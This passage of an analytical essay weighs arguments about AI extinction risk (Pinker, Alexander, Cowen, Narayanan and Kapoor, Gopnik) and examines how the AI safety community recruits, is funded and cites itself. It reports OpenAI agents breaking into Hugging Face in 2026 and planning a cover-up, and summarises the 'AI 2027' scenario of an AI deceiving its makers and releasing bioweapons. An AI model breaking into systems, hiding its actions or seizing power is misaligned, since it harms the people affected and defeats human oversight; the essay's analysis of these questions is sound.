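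Pinker has repeated four arguments in his writing since 2018. He says that intelligence is not a single quantity, that it does not bring a wish to dominate, that a machine clever enough to take over the world would understand what people wanted, and that engineers test things before trusting them with power.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to a machine that knows everything. Alexander's argument needs only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, but he also defends treating intelligence as a quantity. People who do well at one kind of mental test tend to do well at others, a pattern that psychologists call *g* and that Pinker himself has written about. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds, and language models show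 one too. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training for those tasks.

This is good evidence that abilities have risen together, which is almost all Alexander needs to expect GPT-9 to beat GPT-6. It doesn't show that the rise has a single underlying cause. Rich countries tend to have better roads, hospitals and orchestras than poor ones, though nobody thinks a single substance explains all three. Newer models have had more data and computing power and better training, which could improve many separate skills at once. So even if Pinker is right about what intelligence is, he could be wrong about where AI is going.

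He has conceded some of this. According to IT之家, he admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become. But he seems not to have given up the theory. Robbins (2026) read both men's long pieces for *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* and gave Pinker a point for treating intelligence as "a mechanism, not an elixir".

In his reply, Alexander accepts that progress will level off one day, but says nobody has a compelling argument for placing that point just below human ability. That seems right, but nobody has one for placing it far above human ability either. The trend is a reason to expect further progress, but it is much weaker evidence that any system will gain the kind of advantage over humanity that humans have over chimpanzees.

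Pinker also argues that a system, however clever, can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. This part of his argument holds up better, though it is stronger for some subjects than for others. Alexander mentions that an unreleased OpenAI model recently solved Navier-Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. If that result stands, the model needed no laboratory to get it. An agent trying to break into a computer does have to experiment, but it learns almost at once whether each attempt has worked, while experiments in biology take much longer.

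The difference matters for the scenario that Pinker attacks in November. He quotes the ending of "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, in which an AI releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in 2030, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Such a weapon would have to spread without symptoms through people of every age and state of health, then kill them when triggered. It is hard to see how any mind could be confident of this without extensive testing on living people. This objection is strong against this particular scenario, but much weaker against an AI that first takes control of computers, money and factories and can do its biology later.

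The commentator Richard Hanania has a related doubt, because he thinks intelligence brings diminishing returns. Past a certain point, a cleverer general or salesman may not do much better, since luck and other people's choices determine the rest. In *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, Hanania says his emails with Pinker helped shape his thinking on this. He may well be right about a single mind, but a company with one capable AI can run thousands of copies, as OpenAI did in July 2026. Adding copies and speed may keep improving results for longer than adding intelligence does.

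### Domination, misunderstanding and testing

Pinker also thinks that people who fear AI project human nature onto it. In *Enlightenment Now* he argued that human intelligence comes with a taste for dominance because it evolved through competition, and that engineers, who design machines for other purposes, have no reason to add that taste. Critics usually reply with instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI could seek power as a means to many different goals, even without a taste for dominance.

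The break-in at Hugging Face gives some support to both sides. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* describes a message in which one of OpenAI's agents told another to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath". The agents evidently did not share the human attachment to survival, roughly as Pinker would have predicted, but they still broke into the company. People who argue that AI poses an extinction risk can explain the message, since they say that a system protects itself only when its survival helps it achieve its goal. In a swarm, other agents can finish the job. But the episode should make them more careful about saying that any capable system will resist shutdown.

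The argument about misunderstanding concerns stories in which an AI follows an instruction too literally. Pinker finds it absurd that a machine brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains would make elementary mistakes about what its makers meant. In September he stood by his claim that most such scenarios are "preposterous", listing first the machine that turns human bodies into paperclips. Language models have largely vindicated him on this, along with Davis, who made much the same point against Nick Bostrom in 2014.

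But few advocates of the AI-risk case now rely on the idea that an AI would misunderstand people. The AI in "AI 2027" understands its makers perfectly. As Pinker recounts, it waits until people think the safety problem is solved, gives them cures for most diseases, and kills them when they get in its way. OpenAI's agents planned a cover-up, which would have been pointless unless they knew somebody would object. Pinker's argument doesn't answer MIRI's point that a machine can understand human wishes without acting on them.

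Pinker was most clearly wrong about testing. In 2018 he thought it ridiculous to suppose that people who could build such a machine would give it control of the world without first checking how it worked. By September 2026, IT之家 reports, he admitted that he had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He found it ironic that many of the people driving the race came from the community that had warned about the danger. Singal adds that OpenAI did not notice the July break-in until Hugging Face told it. Careful testing is still good advice, and Pinker now wants it, but he can no longer cite it as a reason for optimism.

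Even if all four arguments succeeded, they would show only that certain routes to disaster are unlikely. Someone unconvinced by the case for extinction still has to decide what to believe about a technology that keeps surprising its critics. Pinker reports Alexander's estimates of the risk as ranging from one in five to one in three, without a date, and remarks that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. Robbins quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points". Pinker is right that nobody has measured the risk, but "preposterous" is also an estimate, a very low one, and it is based on no more measurement than Alexander's.

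### The argument about honour

Alexander complained that Pinker had said, or helped other people say, that men fear AI because they are men, that the worriers' "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that everyone should laugh them out of the room. Some of this can be traced to Pinker's 2015 answer to Edge, where he wrote that technological prophets never seem to imagine AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anybody.

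Pinker apologised for any inadvertent offence, called Alexander's brilliance "enviable" and denied ever having called him names. He asked Alexander not to confuse an attack on an idea with an attack on a person. This reply answers only part of the complaint, because Alexander had also objected to other people's posts that Pinker had shared. The remark about men is an argument from motive, so it cannot show that the fear is mistaken. Singal, who gives money to effective altruist causes, makes the same objection to various arguments about how odd the worriers are.

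Pinker and Alexander nearly agree about debates. Pinker regards a formal debate with an audience vote as a spectator sport that rewards quick insults. He has taken part in only one, in which Malcolm Gladwell began by calling his hair effeminate. Alexander accepts that debates are bad for finding the truth. He says he wanted one anyway because he thinks Pinker's writing on AI has been "dishonorable", and he wanted to read it back to Pinker on stage and watch him squirm.

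Pinker and Alexander had been on much better terms. In *A typical essay by Scott Alexander is deeper, better reasoned, better referenced*, Pinker (2021) defended Alexander against the New York Times. The quotation page *Steven Pinker* includes an older passage in which Alexander scolds readers who had lost respect for Pinker over AI. He told them that respect was irrelevant because Pinker was a black box that produced arguments for them to evaluate. That was good advice, and it still applies in 2026. Pinker may owe Alexander an apology for some of the things he shared, but that isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is.

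### Whether they want the same policy

Hollis Robbins, a literary scholar, judged the contest in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, who disliked almost all regulation. Robbins's Rand is unimpressed by both contestants. She says they agree that the machine is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it, and disagree only about its nature.

The two men's proposals mostly support this. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander wants better safety research and international agreements to slow AI down, according to IT之家. Neither asks for the ban that MIRI wants.

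But "regulation" here covers both outside inspection and an international slowdown. Inspectors are fairly cheap, and the danger of bioterrorism alone would justify them, so Pinker and Alexander can both support them without settling their argument about extinction. A slowdown would delay useful medicines as well as dangerous machines. On the rough figures used earlier to test Marc Andreessen's argument, a year's delay prevents as many deaths as it causes if it cuts the chance of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points. Alexander, who puts the risk at 20%, needs the delay to remove only a hundredth of it. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could not justify a year's delay even if it removed the risk entirely. Robbins is right that neither man wants a ban, but their disagreement about the risk affects how much delay each should accept.

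Other opponents also partly agree. In *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, a piece for the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott describes a conversation between Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who fears extinction, and Oren Etzioni, an AI entrepreneur and optimist. Both thought AI should be regulated, but Etzioni said he was terrified of what democratic politics does when it regulates something nobody understands, especially out of fear.

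### Cowen on history and prices

Tyler Cowen, a libertarian economist at George Mason University, distrusts attempts to reason towards a probability of doom. In March 2023 he argued that nobody can foresee AI's effects, just as nobody who saw the first printing presses could have foreseen theirs. He thinks people who reason step by step to an expectation of catastrophe have only an illusion of foresight.

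Alexander called this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", inferring from "nobody knows what will happen" that "it will be fine". *Thursday assorted links* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-writes, calls Alexander's reply a "gross misrepresentation". Cowen complained that Alexander had ignored several of his points: that AI was coming anyway, that China would build it if America didn't, and that people could not make it much safer until they had seen more of it. He also thought Alexander had overlooked Friedrich Hayek's argument that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, and Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can sensibly assign probabilities.

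Cowen's complaint is fair, because most of these arguments are about what to do and do not depend on AI being safe. His point about learning from experience has also gained some support. Researchers learned far more about how agents misbehave from the events of 2026 than they could have from theory alone. But learning this way works only if the early failures are small enough to survive, and we can't assume they will be, because under Knight's kind of uncertainty nobody can assign a probability to catastrophe, including a low one.

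His other challenge is to ask why people who really believe the world is ending don't short the market. Shorting means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back later for less. Anyone who shorts the market because of AI profits only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the money. If prices stay high until everybody dies, the pessimist just loses money every year. A refusal to short is therefore weak evidence of insincerity.

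High share prices are weak evidence of safety, too. In a simple model in which a company pays out all its earnings, the ratio of its share price to those earnings is

P/E = 1 / (r + h − g),

where r is the return investors demand, g is the growth rate they expect, and h is the yearly chance that everything ends. With r at 8%, g at 5% and no risk of doom, shares sell for about 33 times earnings. A 2% yearly chance of doom brings that down to 20. If the same technology also raises expected growth to 7%, the ratio returns to 33. Investors who expected both a boom and a serious danger could pay exactly the same price as investors who expected neither. Liron Shapira, who thinks the danger is grave, made a similar kind of calculation on his podcast and, as the episode's listing on Shapira's site puts it, got "a 20x P/E".

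Interest rates make a better test, and the same listing has a chapter called "Where Cowen Has Me" about them. In "AGI and the EMH" (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish point out that people have less reason to save if they expect either to be dead or to be very rich. With less saving, interest rates should rise. Economists write this roughly as

real interest rate = impatience + θ × growth + h,

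where θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Evan Hubinger's estimate puts h at 1% a year or more, so rates should be at least about one percentage point higher than they would otherwise be. Government borrowing or an ageing population could easily hide a change of that size. If people expected growth to jump from 2% to 10%, rates would rise by eight points with θ at 1, and nobody could miss it. Ordinary interest rates therefore tell strongly against the belief that investors expect an AI boom soon, and only weakly against the belief that they expect doom.

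Investors can also be wrong about dangers with few precedents. American shares reached a record high on 19 February 2020, nearly four weeks after China locked down Wuhan, and then fell by about a third. Cowen's appeal to prices also fits poorly with his appeal to history. If nobody could foresee what printing would do, it isn't clear why bond traders should be able to foresee what AI will do.

### AI as normal technology

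Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people underestimate how long it takes to put an invention to use. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they divide the process into stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations slowly rearrange their work around them. AI can move quickly through the early stages and still take a long time to get through the last.

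Their favourite precedent is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced a big steam engine with a big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they put a small motor on each machine and redesigned the factory around the flow of work. Laws, habits and liabilities slow change further in hospitals, courts and banks, which are usually right to be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

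They compare AI to electricity, which changed nearly everything, but they say people will have time to respond. They also distinguish intelligence from power. Humans dominate the planet because of their tools and institutions, they argue, not because each human has a superior brain, and future humans will have AI among their tools. In their view, the practical problem is to stop a capable system from acquiring power, and they recommend methods that engineers already use, such as monitoring, circuit breakers, and giving each program access only to what it needs.

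They therefore argue that if society cannot predict which disaster will come, it should make itself resilient to many of them, with better cyber defences, protection for whistleblowers and more public expertise. They oppose attempts to confine powerful AI to a few licensed companies, because a single failure at one of them could then do enormous damage. Like Cowen, they think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, but they also explain in detail why the change should be slow, which he does not.

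Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project replied in 2025 that people were already adopting chatbots faster, and with less caution, than the essay allowed. A more serious reply is that the danger could arise inside the AI companies themselves. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face over the internet from inside the company that made them, and hospitals and courts did not have to reorganize first. If AI speeds up AI research, that too will happen first inside a few laboratories, where hardly any of the brakes that Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply.

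The July break-in was also the sort of failure that Narayanan and Kapoor's engineering methods are meant to prevent, so it supports those methods as much as it counts against the theory. At least one of their predictions will help test the theory. They expected that AI would not become much better than trained people at forecasting world events, because the events are so uncertain. Alexander already lists political forecasting among the skills that improve with each generation of models. If the best models become much more accurate than the best human teams, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about one of the human limits they considered hardest to beat.

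In a joint article in November 2025, they and several writers of "AI 2027" agreed that AI would remain a normal technology for now, and that a machine able to do nearly everything people do would not be normal if it arrived soon. The two sides still disagree, mostly about when, or whether, such a machine will arrive.

### AI as a cultural and social technology

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, think it is a mistake to picture a large AI model as a mind. In "Large AI models are cultural and social technologies" (Science, 2025), written with the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans, they argue that a language model resembles a library, a market or a bureaucracy. Each condenses knowledge that people have gathered, discarding most of the detail, so that others can use it. A price reduces thousands of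 decisions about copper to one number, a government form reduces a life to a few boxes, and a language model reduces an enormous amount of writing to patterns from which it can produce more.

If they are right, asking when a model will become smarter than us is rather like asking when a library will. The important questions would be political: who gains when a company summarises everybody's work, what happens to the newspapers and scholars whose writing the model depends on, and whether culture will become more uniform. Societies have faced such questions before, and came to rely on editors, universities and regulators to manage print and markets.

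Gopnik's research with children supports part of this view. In one experiment, she and her colleagues asked people and language models how to draw a circle without a compass, and offered a ruler, a teapot with a round base, and a stove. The ruler is most closely associated with a compass, but the teapot is what works. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, while several of the models available in 2023 did worse. Gopnik took this as a sign that models are good at passing on people's discoveries but poor at making their own.

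That distinction is harder to draw now. A model that solved Navier-Stokes would have found something new, although it would have drawn heavily on existing work. After training models to imitate text, companies now also set them tasks and reward whatever succeeds, which can teach them tricks that nobody wrote down. Farrell and Gopnik's account describes the imitation stage much better than the reward stage, which was largely responsible for the persistence of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

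Their comparison of AI to markets and bureaucracies is also less reassuring than it might seem. Those institutions have caused famines and wars without having minds, and the people inside them often could not prevent the harm. Someone could accept the comparison and still fear, as Bill Joy did, that people will gradually hand decisions over to machines.

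## How the AI safety community formed and how it sustains its views

In the 1990s, a good part of the future AI safety community argued on a mailing list for extropians, one of the movements that Gebru and Torres criticise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson posted there. The community now has its own funders, training programmes, forums and career advisers, so a newcomer can go from reading her first book on AI risk to a paid job in the field while dealing almost entirely with people who take the risk seriously.

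### From a mailing list to a profession

Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became MIRI in 2000, and Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Many recruits found the field through blogs. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many prominent researchers credit his essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction with their decision to join the field.

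University researchers mostly kept their distance from AI safety. David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered the work "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. The community therefore had to build much of what a university would have provided. It also came to prefer its own arrangements, because academic publishing is slow and new models appear every few months.

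Large donations began around 2015, when the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) still described AI safety as a "nascent research community" with no independent conference. By a rough estimate, the field grew about 40% a year, from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in September 2025. Technical researchers doubled to roughly 600, while policy, advocacy and other non-technical staff grew from about 100 to 500.

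These totals come from a list of organisations, so they leave out academics who work on safety outside those organisations. They also include people who mostly work on other things. One Cambridge centre, for example, is listed with 25 staff, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the most advanced AI. Even if the true total is twice as high, the field is small enough for its leading figures to know one another.

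### From a reading group to a job

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton begin their paper "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" (2024) by describing an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and ends up at a company that builds language models. Real students can take much the same route, usually with a fellowship and a grant.

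In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of a philosophy podcast, Ahmed says that recruits to AI safety read Bostrom, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. The recruits tended to have studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and sometimes philosophy or physics. The books, none of them by a critic, present the case for the risk and a moral argument for caring about distant generations. Students who find the argument silly stop coming to meetings, so the group doesn't have to expel doubters. Those who stay organise the next year's meetings.

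Organisers have a strong reason to recruit. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, says that university groups can "drastically increase" the number of students who enter the field. *Now What?*, a post on LessWrong, jokes about a "pyramid scheme argument" in which anyone who brings in two people like herself has doubled her impact. The post points out that if everybody did this, nobody would do the research. The original argument also specifies recruits "like me", and people who recruit others like themselves will tend to reproduce their own opinions.

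On LessWrong the student picks up the field's vocabulary and reads new research soon after it appears, often with detailed criticism in the comments. According to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, moderators read every newcomer's first contribution, and members' votes count for more as their standing rises. More than half of the members it describes work in computing, about two-thirds are atheists, and nearly as many believe that the consequences of an act determine whether it is right. The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot, requires "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators say that a professional job in alignment is not enough to get in. These rules keep out a lot of bad writing, but they also give the most influence to people whose earlier posts the community liked. Newcomers often can't tell whether a post scored low because it was poor or because readers disliked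 its conclusion.

Next she might apply to MATS, a fellowship that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Transformer reports that applications have risen about twentyfold in three years and that getting in is nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Fellows learn how to run experiments and which problems their mentors consider worthwhile. Most applicants probably already accept that AI is dangerous, so mentors are selecting mainly for their approach to the problem. Many newcomers have gone into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to determine what the parts of a neural network do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm "misguided" and attributes it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. University language researchers complain that the trainees keep rediscovering existing methods.

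Some people join much later in life. *New Talent Is Coming to AI Safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were making substantial efforts to move into the field. Such professionals may bring more independent opinions than students, but they still need someone in the field to pay them.

### The funders

If the student wants to do independent research or start an organisation, she will probably need a grant, and Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects the total to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Michel Justen's guide to the AI camps gives a total of $530 million since 2016, which is therefore well out of date.

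*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, compiled in mid-2026, lists the other main funders. Many of its figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Main source of money | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
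| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | Not stated | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than 70% of the 2025 giving in the bulletin and about 56% of the giving expected for 2026. So the field is becoming less dependent on one funder, but much of the change comes from a foundation whose wealth depends on an AI company.

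Grants show applicants which ideas the funders find promising. According to the bulletin, Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research. This helps people its staff already know. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so a couple of people's judgement can decide whether an organisation exists. The rule also lets the funder act quickly. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him start an institute.

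The funder does pay for some criticism. It is the main funder of Transformer, which published the complaint about insularity. In 2023 it held an essay contest to test its views on AI, and one of the two first prizes went to "AGI and the EMH", the sceptical essay about interest rates.

### What happens at work

A job gives newcomers access to unwritten opinions. McLean (2024) says in *Big Picture AI Safety* that many of these opinions exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI companies and shared offices. Knowing people in the field helps a newcomer get that access. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger from the internet.

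Employers sometimes consider candidates' opinions directly. After three people left a safety organisation for a venture that others thought would do harm, one member of the community argued that organisations should be more careful about whom they hire, because funders might now hesitate to support the organisation the three had left. An employer who follows this advice will get more loyal staff but fewer people who might notice a mistake in the group's shared beliefs.

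At an AI company, the pressure can instead discourage talk of the danger. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. If the student takes a job there, she may have to discuss the danger more cautiously than she did in her reading group.

### Ahmed and her colleagues' study

Ahmed and her colleagues call the field an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities:

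- online community-building, through forums and career advice
- forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

They conclude that community-building and knowledge production reinforce each other, according to a talk notice from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. For example, a forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon could give career advisers a reason to send more people into the field. Some of those people might then write the papers and forecasts that persuade the next group.

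The researchers started from a list of grants by the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived donor to effective altruist causes, and observed forums, forecasting sites and competitions. Ahmed told Overthink that much of the research they found was unpaid and posted online without peer review, and that people built quickly on each other's work because they thought the matter was urgent. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes the community's reliance on trust and reputation, and the risk that everyone will think alike. It proposes that researchers publish their materials and let outsiders check their claims. That would help with experiments, but it is less clear how outsiders would check arguments about machines that do not exist yet.

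The study gives a good description of how the community works. But it started from a list of people chosen by a fund that shared the community's beliefs, so the researchers were bound to find those beliefs well represented. They also decided not to examine other communities in depth, so their evidence can't show that AI safety is more closed than the AI ethics community or an ordinary academic field.

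Some of the agreement also follows from the definition of "AI safety researcher". If the term means someone who works on catastrophe, nearly all of them will naturally worry about it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes Ahmed and her colleagues' description of AI safety practitioners as people interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". That description excludes an engineer who tests medical software for dangerous errors but thinks extinction is nonsense. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, points out that lawmakers use "safety" in both this narrow sense and a broader one. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights mostly covered issues such as discrimination and audits, while a 2024 California bill mostly covered mass casualties.

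When somebody posted the paper's abstract on LessWrong, the few commenters complained about its long paragraphs and did not discuss its claims. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) replies more fully to the charge of insularity. He says the community includes people from many countries and professions, and some who would lose money if governments restricted AI. But he counts people who have never called themselves members, such as the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who has long argued that superintelligence is implausible. Frazier was also a Tarbell fellow, a fellowship that 80,000 Hours recommends for building a career in AI safety.

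### Seventeen interviews

McLean's interviews are better evidence of the variety of views. He worked for FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, and spoke to 17 people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024. He found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected. The table gives the number who volunteered each opinion. The rest didn't necessarily disagree, as they may not have discussed the subject.

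| Opinion | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will resemble today's language models | 7 | 4 |
| A misaligned AI might take over | 7 | 2 |
| Regulation would help prevent disaster | 7 | 2 |
| Mechanistic interpretability is a promising approach | 6 | 2 |
| Campaigning for a pause is a good idea | 1 | 3 |

Some of the disagreements are large. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%, and was more worried that a few people would use AI to gain permanent control of wealth and power. She therefore wanted more open models, which many of her colleagues consider dangerous. Alex Turner thought that language models had turned out to be good at understanding what people want, and that any AI takeover would happen because a human had asked for it. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that ignore social rules would destroy the trust banks and courts depend on.

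The interviewees also made many of the complaints that outsiders make. Nine thought the community relied too heavily on abstract theory, and eight called it too insular. Four said that too many members adopt the opinions of a few leaders. Ole Jorgensen, one of the four, suspected that people often defer "when they don't even realize they're deferring".

McLean looked for people with diverse opinions, so his sample probably exaggerates disagreement. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the sample lacked some of the most pessimistic people, and several criticisms of MIRI went largely unanswered. Everyone he approached already accepted, at least to some extent, that AI is an existential risk.

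That last fact largely reconciles McLean's findings with those of Ahmed and her colleagues. A community can select people for one belief without selecting for their other beliefs. Its members may agree that AI could be catastrophic and still argue about when such AI will arrive, how it would cause a catastrophe and what to do about it. Members spend most of their time on these arguments, but an outsider who hears only the shared belief will assume they all think alike.

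### How ethics researchers and accelerationists recruit

AI ethics researchers have their own books, funders and fellowships. Ahmed and Wang both refer to Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* and its idea of a "digital poorhouse", in which automated decisions about welfare or jobs make poor people's lives worse. Students who start with Eubanks learn to ask whom a system harms now, and those who start with Bostrom what a much more capable system might do later, so each group may think the other is worrying about the wrong thing.

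The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* says that the fund and 17 funding partners supported 60 organisations and 14 fellows across 27 countries. More than half of the organisations work on social or environmental justice. The fund praises its grantees for exposing harms to marginalised people and the market power of the largest technology companies. That is a reasonable purpose for a charity, but researchers who think those companies mostly do good would probably apply elsewhere.

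The critics also have their own places to publish. The paper by Ahmed and her colleagues appeared in a special issue of First Monday, the journal that also published Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's paper on TESCREAL. In the introduction to that issue, which Hendrix (2024) quotes in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that a few industrialists' wealth and ideology appear to limit what can be said in computer science publications. Editors who believe this have good reason to publish research on the AI safety community's beliefs, and perhaps less reason to commission a similar study of their own side.

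Accelerationists hardly need fellowships, because companies can offer salaries and shares. The median technical employee at OpenAI earns roughly five times the average computer science doctoral student's stipend, according to Transformer. Qureshi, introducing an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, lists several motives among people in San Francisco's AI industry. Some are sincerely optimistic about what AI will do for humanity, some think its arrival is inevitable, some fear joining a "permanent underclass" if they don't make money in time, and some want to build humanity's successor. People with any of these motives can join a company without believing that AI is safe. But once they own shares in it, they have a financial reason to find arguments for slowing it down unconvincing.

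This selection is also incomplete. Anthropic's founders raised enormous sums while warning about catastrophe, so investors will fund capable people who hold alarming opinions.

### What agreement can tell an outsider

A small bias at each stage can produce near unanimity. Suppose half the students at a first reading group think AI could cause a catastrophe. They then face four further stages: the forum, the fellowship, the grant and the job. If the students who are worried are twice as likely as the others to continue at each stage, then

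final odds = starting odds × 2⁴ = 1 × 16.

Sixteen worried people will get a job for every one who isn't worried, so about 94% of the staff will be worried. If only a fifth of the students had been worried at first, 80% of the staff would still be. Nobody in this example has changed their mind or done anything dishonest. An ethics group would become just as united in the same way if it lost people who are relaxed about technology companies.

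The calculation doesn't use any information about whether AI is dangerous, so it would give the same answer if the worried students were right. Cancer researchers agree almost unanimously that smoking is harmful, and many of them probably chose their careers because they already cared about cancer. That doesn't cast doubt on the link, because outsiders can check the evidence. The case that AI could cause extinction is harder to check, so outsiders are more tempted to rely on the number of experts who believe it, even though selection distorts that number.

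Agreement within the AI safety community would be stronger evidence for its views if members who found serious flaws in the argument for AI risk left. If the argument is bad, someone who has studied it for years has had many chances to notice, so her continued belief is some evidence that it is sound. That evidence is weaker if leaving would mean losing her job and most of her friends.

People who did not come through this route can help correct for it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio made their reputations in ordinary academic research and became alarmed late in their careers. Their agreement is harder to explain by recruitment, although the public hears much more about famous scientists who changed their minds than about those who considered the argument and were not persuaded.

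Surveys of the wider profession avoid that problem. McLean cites one by the research group AI Impacts, in which 2,704 machine learning researchers gave a median probability of 5% that human-level AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. That is far below MIRI's estimate and about half of Evan Hubinger's, so selection may explain much of the difference between the most worried people and everyone else. Selection doesn't explain as well why researchers outside the community don't put the risk near zero. The survey has its own bias, since its respondents had chosen to work on AI, and those who found the question interesting may have been more likely to answer. A better test would be to follow everyone who joins a reading group and ask those who leave whether they found a flaw in the argument or became interested in something else.

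## What co-authorship and citation networks show

Recruitment and funding help explain why people within each community agree. Co-authorship and citation records show whether the AI safety and AI ethics communities work together and draw on each other's papers. Two teams have used these records to measure how far apart the fields are. Both found a wide separation, though some of it comes from how they measured it.

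### Sorting 6,442 papers

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine were general conferences on AI or language processing, and three specialised in ethics or safety. Roytburg and Miller searched the papers for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". On 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords found most of the relevant papers but also matched 41% of those that weren't about safety and 56% of those that weren't about ethics. They therefore used a language model to read the title and abstract of every match and remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

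Each paper's score was the number of safety keywords it matched divided by all the keywords it matched. A paper that scored 1 counted as "pure" safety, one that scored 0 as pure ethics, and anything between as mixed. The two fields were almost equal in size, with 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Roytburg and Miller scored authors the same way, using all their papers together. They then kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked those who had written together. Of these, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 were pure ethics and 2,328, just over half, were mixed.

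"Safety" here covers far more than extinction. The keywords include jailbreaking (tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules) and human feedback, and the language model's instructions listed a method for making chatbots less harmful as an example of a safety paper. Peer-reviewed safety research is also broad. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps the terms that appear together in that research, and the largest cluster concerns people, health and society, including trust and accountability. Many of the safety authors in the network may never have worked on extinction risk, or may think it is nonsense. So the network can't show whether people who fear extinction write papers with people who don't.

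### What chance would produce

Homophily is the tendency of people in a network to form ties within their own group. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations joined two authors from the same side. Some same-side collaborations would happen even if nobody cared which side a partner was on, and how many depends on the sizes of the groups, so the figure alone doesn't show a strong preference.

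Every collaboration has two ends. If one group holds a share *p* of all the ends and the other holds the rest, random pairing produces a same-group share of p² + (1 − p)². A fairer measure of separation subtracts this expected share:

r = (observed within-group share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

An r of 0 means that people pair up as they would by chance, and 1 means that the groups never mix. If the groups hold 60% and 40% of the link ends, chance would put 52% of links within groups (0.36 + 0.16), and the observed 83.1% makes r about 0.65, which is a strong division. If they hold 90% and 10%, chance would put 82% of links within groups, and the same 83.1% makes r only about 0.06, which is hardly any division.

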